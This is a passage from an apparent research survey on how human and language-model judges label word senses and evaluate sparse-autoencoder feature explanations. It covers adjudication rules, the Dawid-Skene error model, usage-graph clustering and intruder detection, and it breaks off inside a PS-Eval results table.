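Judges will disagree about some excerpts, however carefully a researcher chooses the level of detail. Most scores need one label per excerpt, so the researcher has to combine differing answers into one. In sense annotation projects, the organizers decide in advance who judges, what the judges see and how to combine their answers. A researcher who makes these decisions after the answers are in may choose whatever favours the explanation, perhaps without meaning to.

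### Instructions and independence

A project normally starts with written instructions and tries them on a small sample, as OntoNotes did with 50 sentences per word. The main rule Philippov and colleagues gave their three lexicographers was to choose one sense per use. The lexicographers were to assume that a competent writer had one meaning in mind, and to select two senses only if a reader could not tell which one the writer intended. Other rules covered recurring cases, such as counting "water" in "water bottle" as the ordinary noun even though it modifies another noun.

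Judges of feature explanations need similar rules. Their instructions might specify whether "specifically" excludes everything else, and whether the marked token has to fit the explanation or only the passage around it. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) told their annotators to avoid "being overly specific" when interpreting explanations. That favours the broad reader of the "tight end" explanation, but doesn't settle how broad the reading should be.

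The lexicographers' main rule does not apply to features, because a feature's activation has no author who meant something by it, as a word in a sentence does. Judges therefore have no reason to assume that a feature has a single meaning.

The lexicographers worked separately, without seeing one another's choices, the existing label or the sense any model had chosen. However, the screen highlighted senses that an earlier annotation or an automated system had marked as plausible, without showing which source each came from. Their instructions included a warning that the right sense might not be highlighted. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights could still have influenced the choices, but they did not measure the effect. Any influence would probably have raised agreement among the lexicographers and between them and the models.

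Judges of explanations should not see the feature's activations or another judge's answers. If they know that the feature was active on an excerpt, they may interpret the explanation too broadly to make it fit. Rubric scoring reveals this information because judges see only excerpts on which the feature was active.

### A fixed rule for combining answers

Philippov and colleagues set their adjudication rule before applying it to any of the 363 uses. If at least two of the three lexicographers chose the same sense, that sense became the label. If at least two declined to choose, or no two agreed, the use was excluded.

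| Outcome | Uses |
|---|---|
| Kept: all three chose the same sense | 124 |
| Kept: two chose the same sense | 183 |
| Removed: at least two declined to choose | 27 |
| Removed: no two agreed | 29 |

The new label differed from the old one in 211 of the 307 retained uses. None of the three lexicographers could change a label alone, which was a useful safeguard because one of them was also an author of the study. A unanimity rule would have kept only 124 uses. Either rule is defensible, but a researcher who could choose between them after seeing the results could considerably influence the test set.

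Some projects settle disagreements by discussion instead of a vote. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for SAE features that control the personality a model expresses in its writing. Three psychologists judged separately whether steering each feature had the expected effect, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Discussion can correct an oversight that a vote would let stand, but a confident judge may also persuade the others. Only the answers from before the discussion are evidence of reliability, because everyone agrees at the end. Fleiss' kappa for those earlier answers was 0.743 overall, ranging from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness.

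Removing disputed items makes sense for a test set that needs defensible labels, but it can inflate a feature's score. Suppose judges agree on 80 of 100 excerpts, and their answers match the feature's activity on 72 of those. A researcher who drops the other 20 can report an accuracy of 90%. Accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on the disputed excerpts. Researchers should report how many excerpts they removed, and why, beside the score.

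### Reasons for declining

A lexicographer who declined to choose a sense had to give one of three reasons. Each reason has a counterpart in judging explanations and needs a different fix. Each count is the number of uses for which at least one lexicographer gave that reason, and some uses received more than one reason.

| Reason | Example from the lexicographers | Counterpart for an explanation | Repair |
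|---|---|---|---|
| No sense applies (57 uses) | "Mute", of politicians who choose to say nothing. WordNet lists only the inability to speak. | The excerpt has a clear subject that no description mentions, such as "Buffy" when the only description is "separation or protection". | Extend the explanation or add another description |
| Inventory inadequate (34 uses) | "Even" in "even as". WordNet does not list the phrase, and its sense of "even" does not fit. | The explanation covers the right area but does not decide the case. "Pizza and related food items" leaves lasagne open. | Reword the explanation |
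| Input defective (8 uses) | "Missing points of growth 'with the teeth'", a poor translation from French. | The excerpt is garbled, or ends before the words that would settle its meaning. | Replace or lengthen the excerpt |

A single count of failures would hide these differences. For example, if most judges decline because the excerpts are too short, rewriting the explanation won't help.

"No sense applies" is informative only when judges choose among several descriptions. A judge who answers yes or no to one explanation will correctly say no to the "Buffy" excerpt, because it doesn't fit. The researcher learns that the explanation is incomplete only after finding that the feature was active there. In a second round, researchers can then show judges the active excerpts they rejected and ask what those have in common. This round also requires a reason that lexicographers never need, "no common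 pattern", because a feature's excerpts may share nothing that judges can describe.

Judges can also disagree about whether to choose a sense at all. At least one of the three lexicographers declined to choose a sense for 77 uses, but for 50 of those the other two both chose one. One lexicographer reported missing senses more often than the others. The counts in the table therefore reflect how strict each lexicographer was as well as gaps in WordNet.

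### Estimating each judge's error rates

A vote gives every judge equal weight, though some judges are more careful than others. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing the right answers. Applied to yes/no judgements of an explanation, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer as a provisional label for each excerpt.
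2. Calculate how often each judge accepts excerpts with the label "fits", and how often each accepts excerpts with the label "doesn't fit".
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each excerpt fits, given all the judges' answers.
4. Recalculate the rates using these probabilities instead of the provisional labels, and repeat until the figures settle.

The calculation in step 3 is:

P(fits | answers) = π∏ P(aⱼ | fits) / [π∏ P(aⱼ | fits) + (1 − π)∏ P(aⱼ | doesn't fit)]

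Here π is the estimated share of excerpts that fit, aⱼ is judge j's answer, and ∏ multiplies over the judges. Suppose half the excerpts fit, and the method has arrived at these rates:

| Judge | Accepts excerpts that fit | Accepts excerpts that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% |
| B | 95% | 50% |
| C | 95% | 50% |

Judge A rejects an excerpt that B and C accept. If the excerpt fits, the probability of these answers is 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.090. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.238. The probability that the excerpt fits is 0.090/(0.090 + 0.238), or about 0.28. A majority vote would accept the excerpt, but B and C each accept half of the excerpts that don't fit, so their two acceptances are weaker evidence than A's rejection.

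The method needs at least three judges, because two judges' yes/no answers aren't enough to determine all the rates. It also needs enough excerpts per judge to estimate those rates with any precision.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, applied a model of this kind to word senses. They compared the usual checks on trained annotators' labels with a model of labels crowdsourced online from many people. The model gave a degree of certainty for every label, and the crowdsourced labels cost less than half as much to collect. They conclude that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good corpus, because many mediocre annotators can together determine a label if their error rates are known, and annotators who agree may share a mistake.

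The model also fails when judges share mistakes, because it assumes that they err independently. If a panel consists of one person and two copies of a language model that always give the same answer, the majority answer is always the copies' answer. The method therefore estimates that the copies never err and attributes every disagreement to the person's mistakes. Adding more copies would strengthen this wrong conclusion.

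### Disagreement as information

Dawid and Skene's method and voting both assume that every item has one right label. Some researchers instead regard disagreement as information about the text that adjudication throws away. Philippov and colleagues give each use in their test set one label because they need to rank systems, but they also publish each lexicographer's choices and comments.

In the CoMeDi shared task, research teams competed to predict annotators' judgments and disagreements on the same data. Annotators had read pairs of passages containing the same word and rated how closely its two meanings were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). Schlechtweg, Choppa and colleagues (2025), in *CoMeDi Shared Task*, asked the teams to predict each pair's median rating in one subtask and to rank pairs by disagreement in the other, measured as the average difference between two annotators'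 ratings. For example, a pair rated 2, 2, 3 has a disagreement of 0.67 and a pair rated 1, 2, 4 has a disagreement of 2.0, but both have a median of 2, and an adjudicated label of 2 would hide the difference between them.

The CoMeDi shared task data covered seven languages, with about 48,000 training pairs for predicting median ratings and 82,000 for predicting disagreement. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) report the best official results in *Funzac at CoMeDi Shared Task*. The systems were much better at predicting the typical rating than at predicting where people would differ. For medians, the top system reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.656, compared with 0.123 for the organisers' baseline. For disagreement, the best rank correlation was 0.226, compared with 0.118 for the baseline, and on English it was only 0.078. Disagreement may be harder to predict partly because a disagreement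 score based on a few ratings is noisy.

This matters to anyone who hopes to use a panel of models to find the excerpts people would disagree about. *JuniperLiu at CoMeDi Shared Task* (2024) describes an entry built on a similar idea, with each system representing one human annotator. The low scores for predicting disagreement are a reason for caution, though the much stronger language models of 2026 might do better.

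Disagreement can also affect later steps of an analysis. Arefyev (2025) points out that when researchers build graphs of a word's uses to study changes in meaning, how they process the graph depends on how much the judges disagree.

Researchers who study features can do more with disagreement than lexicographers can, because they can check each reading against the activations. For instance, the broad and narrow readers of the "tight end" explanation each got a different excerpt wrong. A single adjudicated reading would have hidden this. With both sets of answers, the researcher can see that neither "any football position" nor "tight ends only" describes the feature.

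### Can language models replace human judges?

Philippov and colleagues compared their lexicographers with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, three leading models of mid-2026. The table shows the average Cohen's kappa for each kind of pair of judges on the 307 uses they kept.

| Pair | WordNet senses | Glite concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two lexicographers | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| A lexicographer and a model | 0.549 | 0.812 |
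| Two models | 0.788 | 0.932 |

With the coarser Glite concepts, models agreed with lexicographers about as well as lexicographers agreed with one another (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.024 to 0.037). The models did slightly worse with three public sets of coarse senses, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. With WordNet's fine senses, the models fell short by about 0.05, which was statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.092 to −0.007).

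The adjudication rule may account for part of the models' shortfall on fine-grained senses. It removed the 29 uses on which no two lexicographers agreed, which raised the lexicographers' measured agreement. If the models had matched one of the three lexicographers on every one of those uses, including them would reduce the gap in raw agreement from about 5 percentage points to about 2. The models also had to choose a sense every time, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would recognise a use that has no good answer. Feature judges in detection scoring are similarly restricted, because they can only answer yes or no.

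The models' agreement with one another is harder to interpret. Philippov and colleagues warn that it partly reflects shared biases, since the models learned from overlapping text. A panel of models can unanimously choose a sense that lexicographers reject. In a news report about a "180-page negotiation text", all three models took "negotiation" to mean a discussion intended to produce an agreement, but all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating. One lexicographer explained that the text was a document produced as part of that process.

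A panel of similar models is therefore less reliable than its size suggests. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when they err independently, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. Kappa can rise as a panel loses independence. When Philippov and colleagues added GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to the panel of lexicographers, Fleiss' kappa for the coarse concepts rose from 0.805 to 0.820. Most of that increase comes from agreement between the two models, which are one of the ten pairs on the enlarged panel.

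These results support using a model to judge broad explanations, if it reads explanations about as well as it chooses word senses. They give less support for using a model to decide whether an excerpt fits "plural nouns in scientific writing" or a closely related description. The lexicographers' own kappa of 0.600 is also low, so replacing the model with one person would not make fine distinctions reliable.

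People can save time by reviewing only the cases on which models disagree. Philippov and colleagues selected their 363 uses in a similar way, which was efficient for finding errors but could not reveal any that the models accepted. They recommend that people also review a random sample of the undisputed cases, but they have not yet done this. If people checked 200 randomly chosen excerpts on which the models agreed and overturned none of the labels, the error rate among such excerpts would probably be below about 1.5%.

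Who should judge an explanation depends on what it is for. Zhang and colleagues needed psychologists to recognise personality traits, and a feature for Korean text needs a judge who reads Korean. If an explanation is meant for general readers, though, a specialist may understand it when those readers would not.

### What interpretability studies report

Several interpretability studies from 2026 compare judges, including those by Jin and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, but they test different things and use different statistics. *From Input to Output* includes a human check of its explanations. Liu and Deng's *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares a language model's judgements with a fixed rule.

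| Study | Who was compared | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Three people, each with GPT-5-mini | 30 features | 97.3% of predictions |
| *From Input to Output* | Two researchers | 40 features | Weighted kappa 0.841 for plausibility; kappa 0.576 for relation labels |
| *From Input to Output* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol | 250 features | 87.1% and 80.4% of pass/fail decisions |
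| Zhang and colleagues | Psychologists' consensus and Qwen3-235B | 723 features | Model kept 74.6% of the features that the psychologists kept |
| Liu and Deng | A rule and Llama 3 70B | 2,000 features per layer | Kappa 0.83 |

The highest figure, 97.3%, is weak evidence of how people read explanations. Jin and colleagues' annotators wrote their own explanations from the activating excerpts instead of applying the model's, then used them to predict which of 15 new excerpts would activate the feature. The match rate therefore compares two whole procedures, each with its own explanation. Jin and colleagues give no chance-corrected figure. If people and the model each predicted activation for half the excerpts, 97.3% would correspond to a kappa of 0.95, but if they did so for only 5%, kappa would be 0.72. The three annotators' feature scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86,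 a wide range that the average match rate does not show.

The two researchers in *From Input to Output* worked independently, without seeing the system's scores. They rated from 1 to 5 how plausibly each explanation connected a feature's input with its effect on the output, and their ratings agreed well. They also labelled each connection as "equivalent" (input and output express the same concept), "shift" (the concepts differ but are connected) or "break" (no connection is apparent). A feature that is active on "cat" and promotes "cute" would be a shift. The researchers chose the same label for 28 of the 40 features (70%), but with such a small sample, the underlying rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%.

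The lower agreement matters because one of the study's main findings depends on these labels. Among features with reliable explanations of both input and output, a language model classified 70.7% as shifts or breaks. If people mostly confuse shifts with breaks, the finding is unaffected, since both count as a difference in meaning. If they confuse shifts with equivalents, the percentage depends on who does the labelling. The overall kappa doesn't show which categories were confused, but a table of the two researchers' labels would.

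Liu and Deng's kappa of 0.83 measures agreement between a rule and Llama 3 70B, with no human judge. The rule uses the ten tokens most closely tied to a feature, such as "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". It classes the feature as semantic if the tokens are similar in spelling and in the studied model's internal representation, and if the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. Llama 3 70B judged the same features without access to the rule's results. The close agreement suggests that the rule can replace this model judge with much less computation. It is weaker evidence that people would agree with either, though Liu and Deng set the rule's thresholds after inspecting features by hand.

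Zhang and colleagues published counts that allow a fuller comparison. The psychologists and the model each decided which of 723 candidate features had the expected effect on personality. They judged text the model produced under steering, not written explanations.

| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
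| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the model recovered 103 of the psychologists' 138 features, or 74.6%. But the model kept 286 features, so its precision, the share of its choices that the psychologists also made, was only 36%. A random selection of 286 would have included about 55 of the psychologists' features. Raw agreement was 70% and agreement expected by chance was 56%, which gives a kappa of about 0.31. The paper does not report the precision or kappa, which are calculated here from its published counts. The psychologists reached a much higher kappa of 0.743 among themselves before discussion, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the model's is based on the psychologists' consensus and theirs on individual answers.

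Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is a useful assistant but people must still check its work. In their final procedure, one psychologist audits the model's labels and refers uncertain cases to a panel of three. Auditing only the features the model had kept would cut the psychologist's reading by 60%, from 723 features to 286, but would miss a quarter of the good ones. Unlike the lexicographers in their review, the psychologist starts from the model's answer. Having the psychologist judge some features without seeing that answer would show how much it influences the audit.

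## Can uses be compared without a list of senses?

Many disagreements in sense annotation arise because annotators have to fit each use of a word into someone else's list of senses. Annotators can instead read two sentences that contain the same word and judge whether, or how closely, its meanings match. Uses that match form groups, which can serve as senses without anyone writing definitions first. Judges could compare a feature's activating excerpts in the same way before anyone tries to explain the feature.

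### Same meaning or different?

In the simplest version of the task, annotators judge, yes or no, whether a word means the same in two sentences. For *WiC* (short for Word-in-Context), Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) collected pairs of sentences that share a noun or verb. "Bed" has different meanings in the bed of a river and the bed someone sleeps in, while "window" means the same in "the expanded window will give us time" and "a two-hour window of clear weather". The sentences are usage examples from WordNet, the online dictionary Wiktionary and VerbNet, a database of verbs. A pair counts as a match if the source lists both examples under one sense, so the answer key still depends on a sense list, though the annotators never see it.

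Four annotators, none of them lexicographers, each judged 100 WiC pairs. On average they were right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 79% to 82%. Two of them judged the same 50 pairs and agreed on 80%. Minegishi and colleagues later reused WiC pairs in PS-Eval, a benchmark that tests SAE features.

These pairs were the easier ones, because Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had removed pairs whose two senses were neighbours in WordNet or belonged to the same broad category. On a sample of 100 removed pairs, two annotators averaged only 57%. They presumably understood the sentences but had no way of knowing which closely related uses WordNet lists as separate senses.

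Language models have the same difficulty. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave "club" two meanings because one sentence was about a social or sporting club and the other about a decision-making body. Under the human label, both meant an organised group. Zhou and colleagues tested six openly available models on new pairs, with and without a list of candidate senses in the prompt. The list raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 81.0% on coarse distinctions and from 67.7% to 71.9% on fine ones.

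Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering raised accuracy further on coarse distinctions, to 84.9% with the list, but slightly lowered it on fine ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model asked for reasons focuses on small differences in context that don't amount to a different sense. They also caution that granularity may not explain the whole gain, because a list of senses supplies information about the word as well as showing how finely to divide its senses. The models they tested are well behind the best of late 2026. A stronger model would probably score higher, but without a list it would still have to guess how fine a distinction the questioner intends.

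### Rating similarity on a scale

A yes/no answer cannot record the cases in between. In *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2013) had untrained annotators rate pairs of uses from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical), or answer "I don't know". Each word usually had ten sentences, which make 45 possible pairs, and annotators rated every pair. Three annotators covered 34 words in the first round, and eight covered 26 words in the second.

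One pair of sentences used the verb "dismiss". The first was a warning that it is easy to "dismiss our actions as irrelevant", and the second was advice to thank one's inner "Gremlin" for its opinion and then dismiss it. The eight ratings were 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. An average of about 3 seems right, because dismissing a Gremlin involves both sending it away and disregarding it. If the raters had worked from a list that separated those two senses, they would have had to choose one.

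Ratings in the middle of the scale (2, 3 or 4) made up 52% of the total in the first round and 39% in the second. The average rank correlation between two annotators was 0.55 in the first round and 0.62 in the second, so annotators ordered the pairs similarly even though they often chose different numbers.

Erk and colleagues also tested whether the ratings behave like distances. They defined the distance between two uses as 6 minus their average rating, and checked whether, for any three uses, the longest distance was no more than the other two combined. This held for 99.2% of triples in the first round and all of them in the second, so annotators can skip some pairs. If A and B are rated identical and so are B and C, both distances are 1, so A and C are at most 2 apart and would be rated at least 4. This helps only when the uses are very similar, because if both known ratings are 3, the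 distances add up to 6 and the third rating could be anything.

### From rated pairs to groups of uses

Schlechtweg, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2021) turned such ratings into senses in *DWUG*. To track how words change meaning over time, they collected about 100,000 judgements for 168 words in English, German, Swedish and Latin. For each word they built a usage graph, a network in which each point is one use and each line joins two uses that annotators compared. The scale ran from 1 to 4, as in the CoMeDi data, with 2 for distantly related and 3 for closely related. The weight of a line is the median rating minus 2.5, so it is positive for a median of 3 or 4 and negative for a median of 1 or 2.

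A program then looks for the grouping C with the smallest loss:

L(C) = sum of positive weights between groups + sum of negative weights within groups, ignoring the minus signs

The loss grows whenever the grouping separates uses that annotators found similar or joins uses they found different. Six constructed uses of "mouth" show how this works:

- A: "She opened her mouth to answer."
- B: "The dentist looked into his mouth."
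- C: "Ships anchored at the mouth of the river."
- D: "Salt water enters the river's mouth at high tide."
- E: "We pitched the tent at the mouth of the cave."
- F: "With four mouths to feed, they took in lodgers."

Suppose the median ratings are as follows.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | | | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | | | | 3 | 1 |
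| E | | | | | 1 |

The ratings conflict at one point. Annotators rated the cave's mouth (E) as closely related to the mouth the dentist looked into (B), but only distantly related to the mouth that opened to answer (A). No grouping that keeps A and B together can fit both ratings.

| Grouping | Loss |
|---|---|
| A, B / C, D, E / F | 0.5 |
| A, B, F / C, D, E | 1.5 |
| A, B, E / C, D / F | 1.5 |
| A, B / C, D / E / F | 1.5 |
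| Every use separate | 4.5 |
| All six together | 12.0 |

The first grouping has the lowest loss of the 203 possible ones. Its senses are a part of the body, an opening in a landscape and a person who needs food. Its only loss comes from separating B and E, which have a positive weight of 0.5, but the other ratings outweigh this. The program was not given the number of senses in advance.

A program cannot check every grouping of 200 uses, so Schlechtweg and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for a good approximation. *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020), a competition on detecting changes in meaning, used the same clustering method because it had outperformed the alternatives in a simulation.

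Collecting the ratings takes the most work. Comparing every pair of n uses takes n(n − 1)/2 ratings, or 19,900 for 200 uses. Schlechtweg and colleagues therefore worked in rounds. In the first, annotators compared a tenth of the uses, rating about 30% of the pairs among them, and the program formed provisional groups. In the second, annotators compared each remaining use with the groups found so far. In later rounds, they repeated this and also compared the uses that matched no group with one another. If annotators differed by two points or more on a pair, another annotator rated it. The 40 English words had 189 uses each on average, which makes about 17,800 pairs per word, but annotators made only about 725 judgements per word.

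When two annotators rated the same pair, they gave the same rating in 61% to 69% of cases, depending on the language, and differed by more than one point in fewer than 5%. Many of the larger differences came from ambiguous sentences. In one German example, a man has the hard stare of an *abgebrüht* haddock, where *abgebrüht* could mean either blanched or hard-nosed. The groups are robust to a fair amount of such noise. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the English annotations with random ones, more than 80% of uses on average stayed in the right group.

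The Latin annotators, who were not native speakers, found it difficult to compare two uses, so they compared each use with every definition in a dictionary. The definitions became points in the graph. This method requires a list of senses again, but the ratings can be used to correct the list. For *sacramentum*, for example, the program put two of the dictionary's senses into one group.

Programs can also supply the ratings, with mixed results so far. In *The DURel Annotation Tool*, Schlechtweg, Virk and colleagues (2023) tested one on six real uses of "arm". The program separated arms of the sea from the rest but merged arms of the body with weapons. They then compared its groups with a lexicographer's for 18 Swedish words, using an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The average was 0.34. Two words scored 1, but eight scored 0 or slightly less.

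### Words whose uses do not form groups

A clustering program will usually return groups whether or not there are any to find, and some methods always do. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) concerns programs that sort uses into senses without a dictionary. In one set of its experiments, the program chose the number of groups with a score that is defined only for two or more groups, so every word with at least three uses was given at least two senses. Usage graphs don't have this fault, because a single group has no loss if all the ratings are 3 or 4.

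McCarthy, Apidianaki and Erk (2016), in *Word Sense Clustering and Clusterability*, argue that researchers should first ask how well a word's uses divide at all. "Crane" divides easily into a bird and a lifting device. "Thing" takes nearly all its meaning from context, so no set of senses would suit it. They call this property clusterability and borrow several measures of it from machine learning. The one that worked best on average was separability:

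SEP = L(k) / L(k − 1)

L(k) is the sum of squared distances from each use to the centre of its group, for the best division into k groups. A low SEP means that going from k−1 to k groups made the groups much tighter. Suppose four uses lie on a line at 1, 2, 9 and 10. Their squared distances add up to 65 as one group and 1 as two groups, so SEP is 1/65, or about 0.02. If the uses lie at 1, 4, 7 and 10, the sums are 45 and 9, and SEP is 0.20. Dividing these evenly spaced uses in two still reduces the distances, so a reduction alone doesn't show that there are two senses.

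McCarthy and colleagues placed real uses in such a space with data on 45 words, each in ten sentences, for which people had already suggested English substitutes and Spanish translations. They represented each use as a list of counts showing how often people had offered each substitute. They then compared SEP with the similarity ratings that Erk and colleagues had collected for the same sentences. If a word's uses divide cleanly, most of those ratings should be 1 or 5.

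SEP had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the share of ratings between 2 and 4, so words that looked hard to divide did tend to get more intermediate ratings. The average comes from three comparisons of only 10 to 29 words each, and one of the three was not statistically significant. The relationship is clearest in individual words:

| | "fire" (verb) | "solid" (adjective) |
|---|---|---|
| SEP, from English substitutes | 0.12 | 0.58 |
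| Ratings between 2 and 4 | 17% | 63% |
| Rank correlation between annotators | 0.93 | 0.49 |

People replaced "fire" with "shoot" and "launch" in one group of sentences and with "sack" and "dismiss" in the other, and the two groups had no substitute in common. The program also produced two groups for "solid", but "strong", "firm" and "sound" appeared in both. An annotator who had to assign each use of "solid" to one group would often choose arbitrarily. McCarthy and colleagues recommend graded descriptions for words like this and, in extreme cases, no clustering, but they don't say where the cutoff should be.

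Some uses of a word can also be easy to group by sense while others are not. Annotators gave an average of 4.7 to two uses of "post" that meant a job, and 5.0 to two about fence posts. But they rated a use about a border post 3.3 against one of the fence-post sentences and 2.3 against the other. Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, concludes from work of this kind that a good model of meaning should not depend on a finite list of senses.

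### Finding the intruder

Interpretability researchers also use a comparison task. A low score for an explanation may mean that the explanation is bad or that the feature has no short description in English. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) try to remove this uncertainty by leaving out the explanation. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell its activating excerpts from others, even if the person cannot say how.

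In the main test, intruder detection, a judge sees five excerpts of 32 tokens each. The feature is active in four of them. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and the judge has to pick it out. A program highlights the active tokens in the four excerpts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. The four active excerpts always come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so they activate it about equally strongly. A judge who guessed at random would be right 20% of the time.

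Paulo and Belrose themselves judged 56 features from four SAEs trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the active excerpts came from the top tenth. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, though features usually came out somewhat less interpretable by its scores than by theirs.

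The human scores for individual features are rough, because most are based on only 10 to 20 tests. With ten tests, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. The judges were also experts who had designed the task, so other people might do worse. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69.

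Paulo and Belrose then changed the test so that the feature was active in all five excerpts and the intruder differed only in how strongly. If a feature responded to one thing and was either on or off, weak and strong excerpts would look alike and judges would do no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among the strongest excerpts up to 51% of the time. It found a strong intruder among weak excerpts only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong excerpt looked like the most typical example, so the model picked one of the weak ones as the intruder.

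These results rule out the idea that most of the features are both on/off and monosemantic, but they don't show which condition fails. A feature might respond to one thing in varying degrees, or to one thing strongly and another weakly.

Their second method, example embedding scoring, replaces the judge with a small model that converts each excerpt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For a new active excerpt q, the program calculates:

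Δ = average similarity of q to active excerpts − average similarity of q to inactive excerpts

It does the reverse for an inactive excerpt, and the score reflects how well these differences separate the two kinds of excerpt. The method is fast, but its scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for the language model's scores. It also distinguished strong from weak excerpts little better than chance, except for those in the top tenth. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model's representation covers the whole passage and depends little on which tokens are highlighted.

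### What intruder detection misses

A high intruder score doesn't show that a feature has only one meaning. Suppose half of a feature's excerpts are about buffers and half are about the television character Buffy, and a judge recognises both subjects but knows nothing else about the feature. The four active excerpts can fall in three ways:

| Active excerpts | Probability | What the judge sees | Chance of success |
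|---|---|---|---|
| All four on one subject | 1/8 | One excerpt that doesn't fit | 100% |
| Two on each subject | 3/8 | Two pairs and one left over | 100% |
| Three on one subject, one on the other | 1/2 | Two excerpts that don't fit | 50% |

The judge would succeed 75% of the time, which is better than the human average for real features. If only a tenth of the excerpts were about Buffy, the figure would rise to 85%, so a rarer second meaning is even easier to miss. A judge who noticed that the highlighted words all begin with "buff" could get every test right.

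Drawing the four excerpts from the same tenth of the activation range can hide a second meaning completely. If the strong activations were all about buffers and the weak ones all about Buffy, the two subjects would never appear in the same test. The test with intruders of different strength might then show that the excerpts differ, but not how. Embedding scores can also miss a second meaning, because a new excerpt about Buffy may be similar to only half of the active excerpts and still be closer on average to the whole set than to random text.

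### Rating pairs of excerpts

Graded comparison could show the groups directly. This is a proposal, not an established method, though a technique called PRISM already has a program cluster a feature's excerpts. The procedure would follow the one for usage graphs:

1. Draw excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths and mark the active tokens.
2. Show judges two excerpts at a time, and have them rate from 1 to 4 how closely related the marked parts are, or answer "cannot decide".
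3. Take the median rating for each pair, subtract 2.5, and search for the grouping with the smallest loss.
4. Describe each group, and test the descriptions on new excerpts.

For the "buff" feature, pairs of excerpts on the same subject should get ratings of 3 or 4 and mixed pairs should get 1, producing two groups. A feature with one narrow meaning should get high ratings throughout. If most ratings were 2 or 3, as for "solid", a researcher would have little reason to write separate descriptions. If nearly all were 1, the judges would have found no connection between the excerpts.

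The number of ratings needed rises quickly with the number of excerpts. Comparing every pair among the 40 excerpts that Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer model would take 780 ratings, and 100 excerpts would take 4,950. Working in rounds would require far fewer. With 100 excerpts, judges could start with ten and rate 14 of their 45 pairs. If two groups emerged, comparing the other 90 excerpts with one member of each would take 180 more ratings. The total would be 194, about 4% of all the pairs, not counting repeat ratings to check for errors. A first sample of ten has a 60% chance of missing a group that makes up 5% of the excerpts, so judges would also need to compare with one another any excerpts that matched neither group.

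Judges of word uses know what to compare because both sentences contain the same word. Two excerpts for a feature may share no word, and they can be alike in different respects. Erk and colleagues cite an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which Jamaica resembles Cuba in geography and Cuba resembles Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. Similarly, the excerpt "will return to" resembles "forced to retreat" because both can describe movement, and it resembles "a return of responsibility" because both contain "return", but the last two excerpts have little in common with each other. Such ratings would not behave like distances, so it would be risky to skip pairs on the assumption that they do. Judges could reduce the problem by rating meaning and wording separately.

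A language model could supply most of the ratings cheaply, but its errors could change the number of groups. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested drew distinctions that were too fine, which would split one meaning into several. The program that rated uses of "arm" merged two meanings. Accuracy also varies by language. Sarumi and colleagues report that the best system in the CoMeDi shared task reached an alpha of 0.75 against the median human rating in Spanish, but only 0.42 in Chinese. Before relying on a model's groups, researchers should have people rate some of the same pairs and check that the human ratings produce the same groups.

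## What do sense-labelled texts show about features?

Comparing a feature's excerpts in pairs takes time, but annotators have already marked the senses of words in many texts. Researchers can run a model on those texts and check whether its features activate differently when a word's meaning changes. This tests the features directly, because it requires no explanation or judge.

### The strongest feature in two sentences

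Minegishi and colleagues built their benchmark, PS-Eval, from Word-in-Context sentence pairs. They kept 1,112 pairs whose shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half the pairs, and different meanings in the rest. For each sentence, they noted which SAE feature was most active at the shared word. Ideally, the strongest feature should be the same in both sentences if and only if the word's meaning is the same.

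The table shows the result for an openly available SAE trained on GPT-2 small. The counts are approximate because they come from the published rates.

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | 523 (true positives) | 345 (false positives) |
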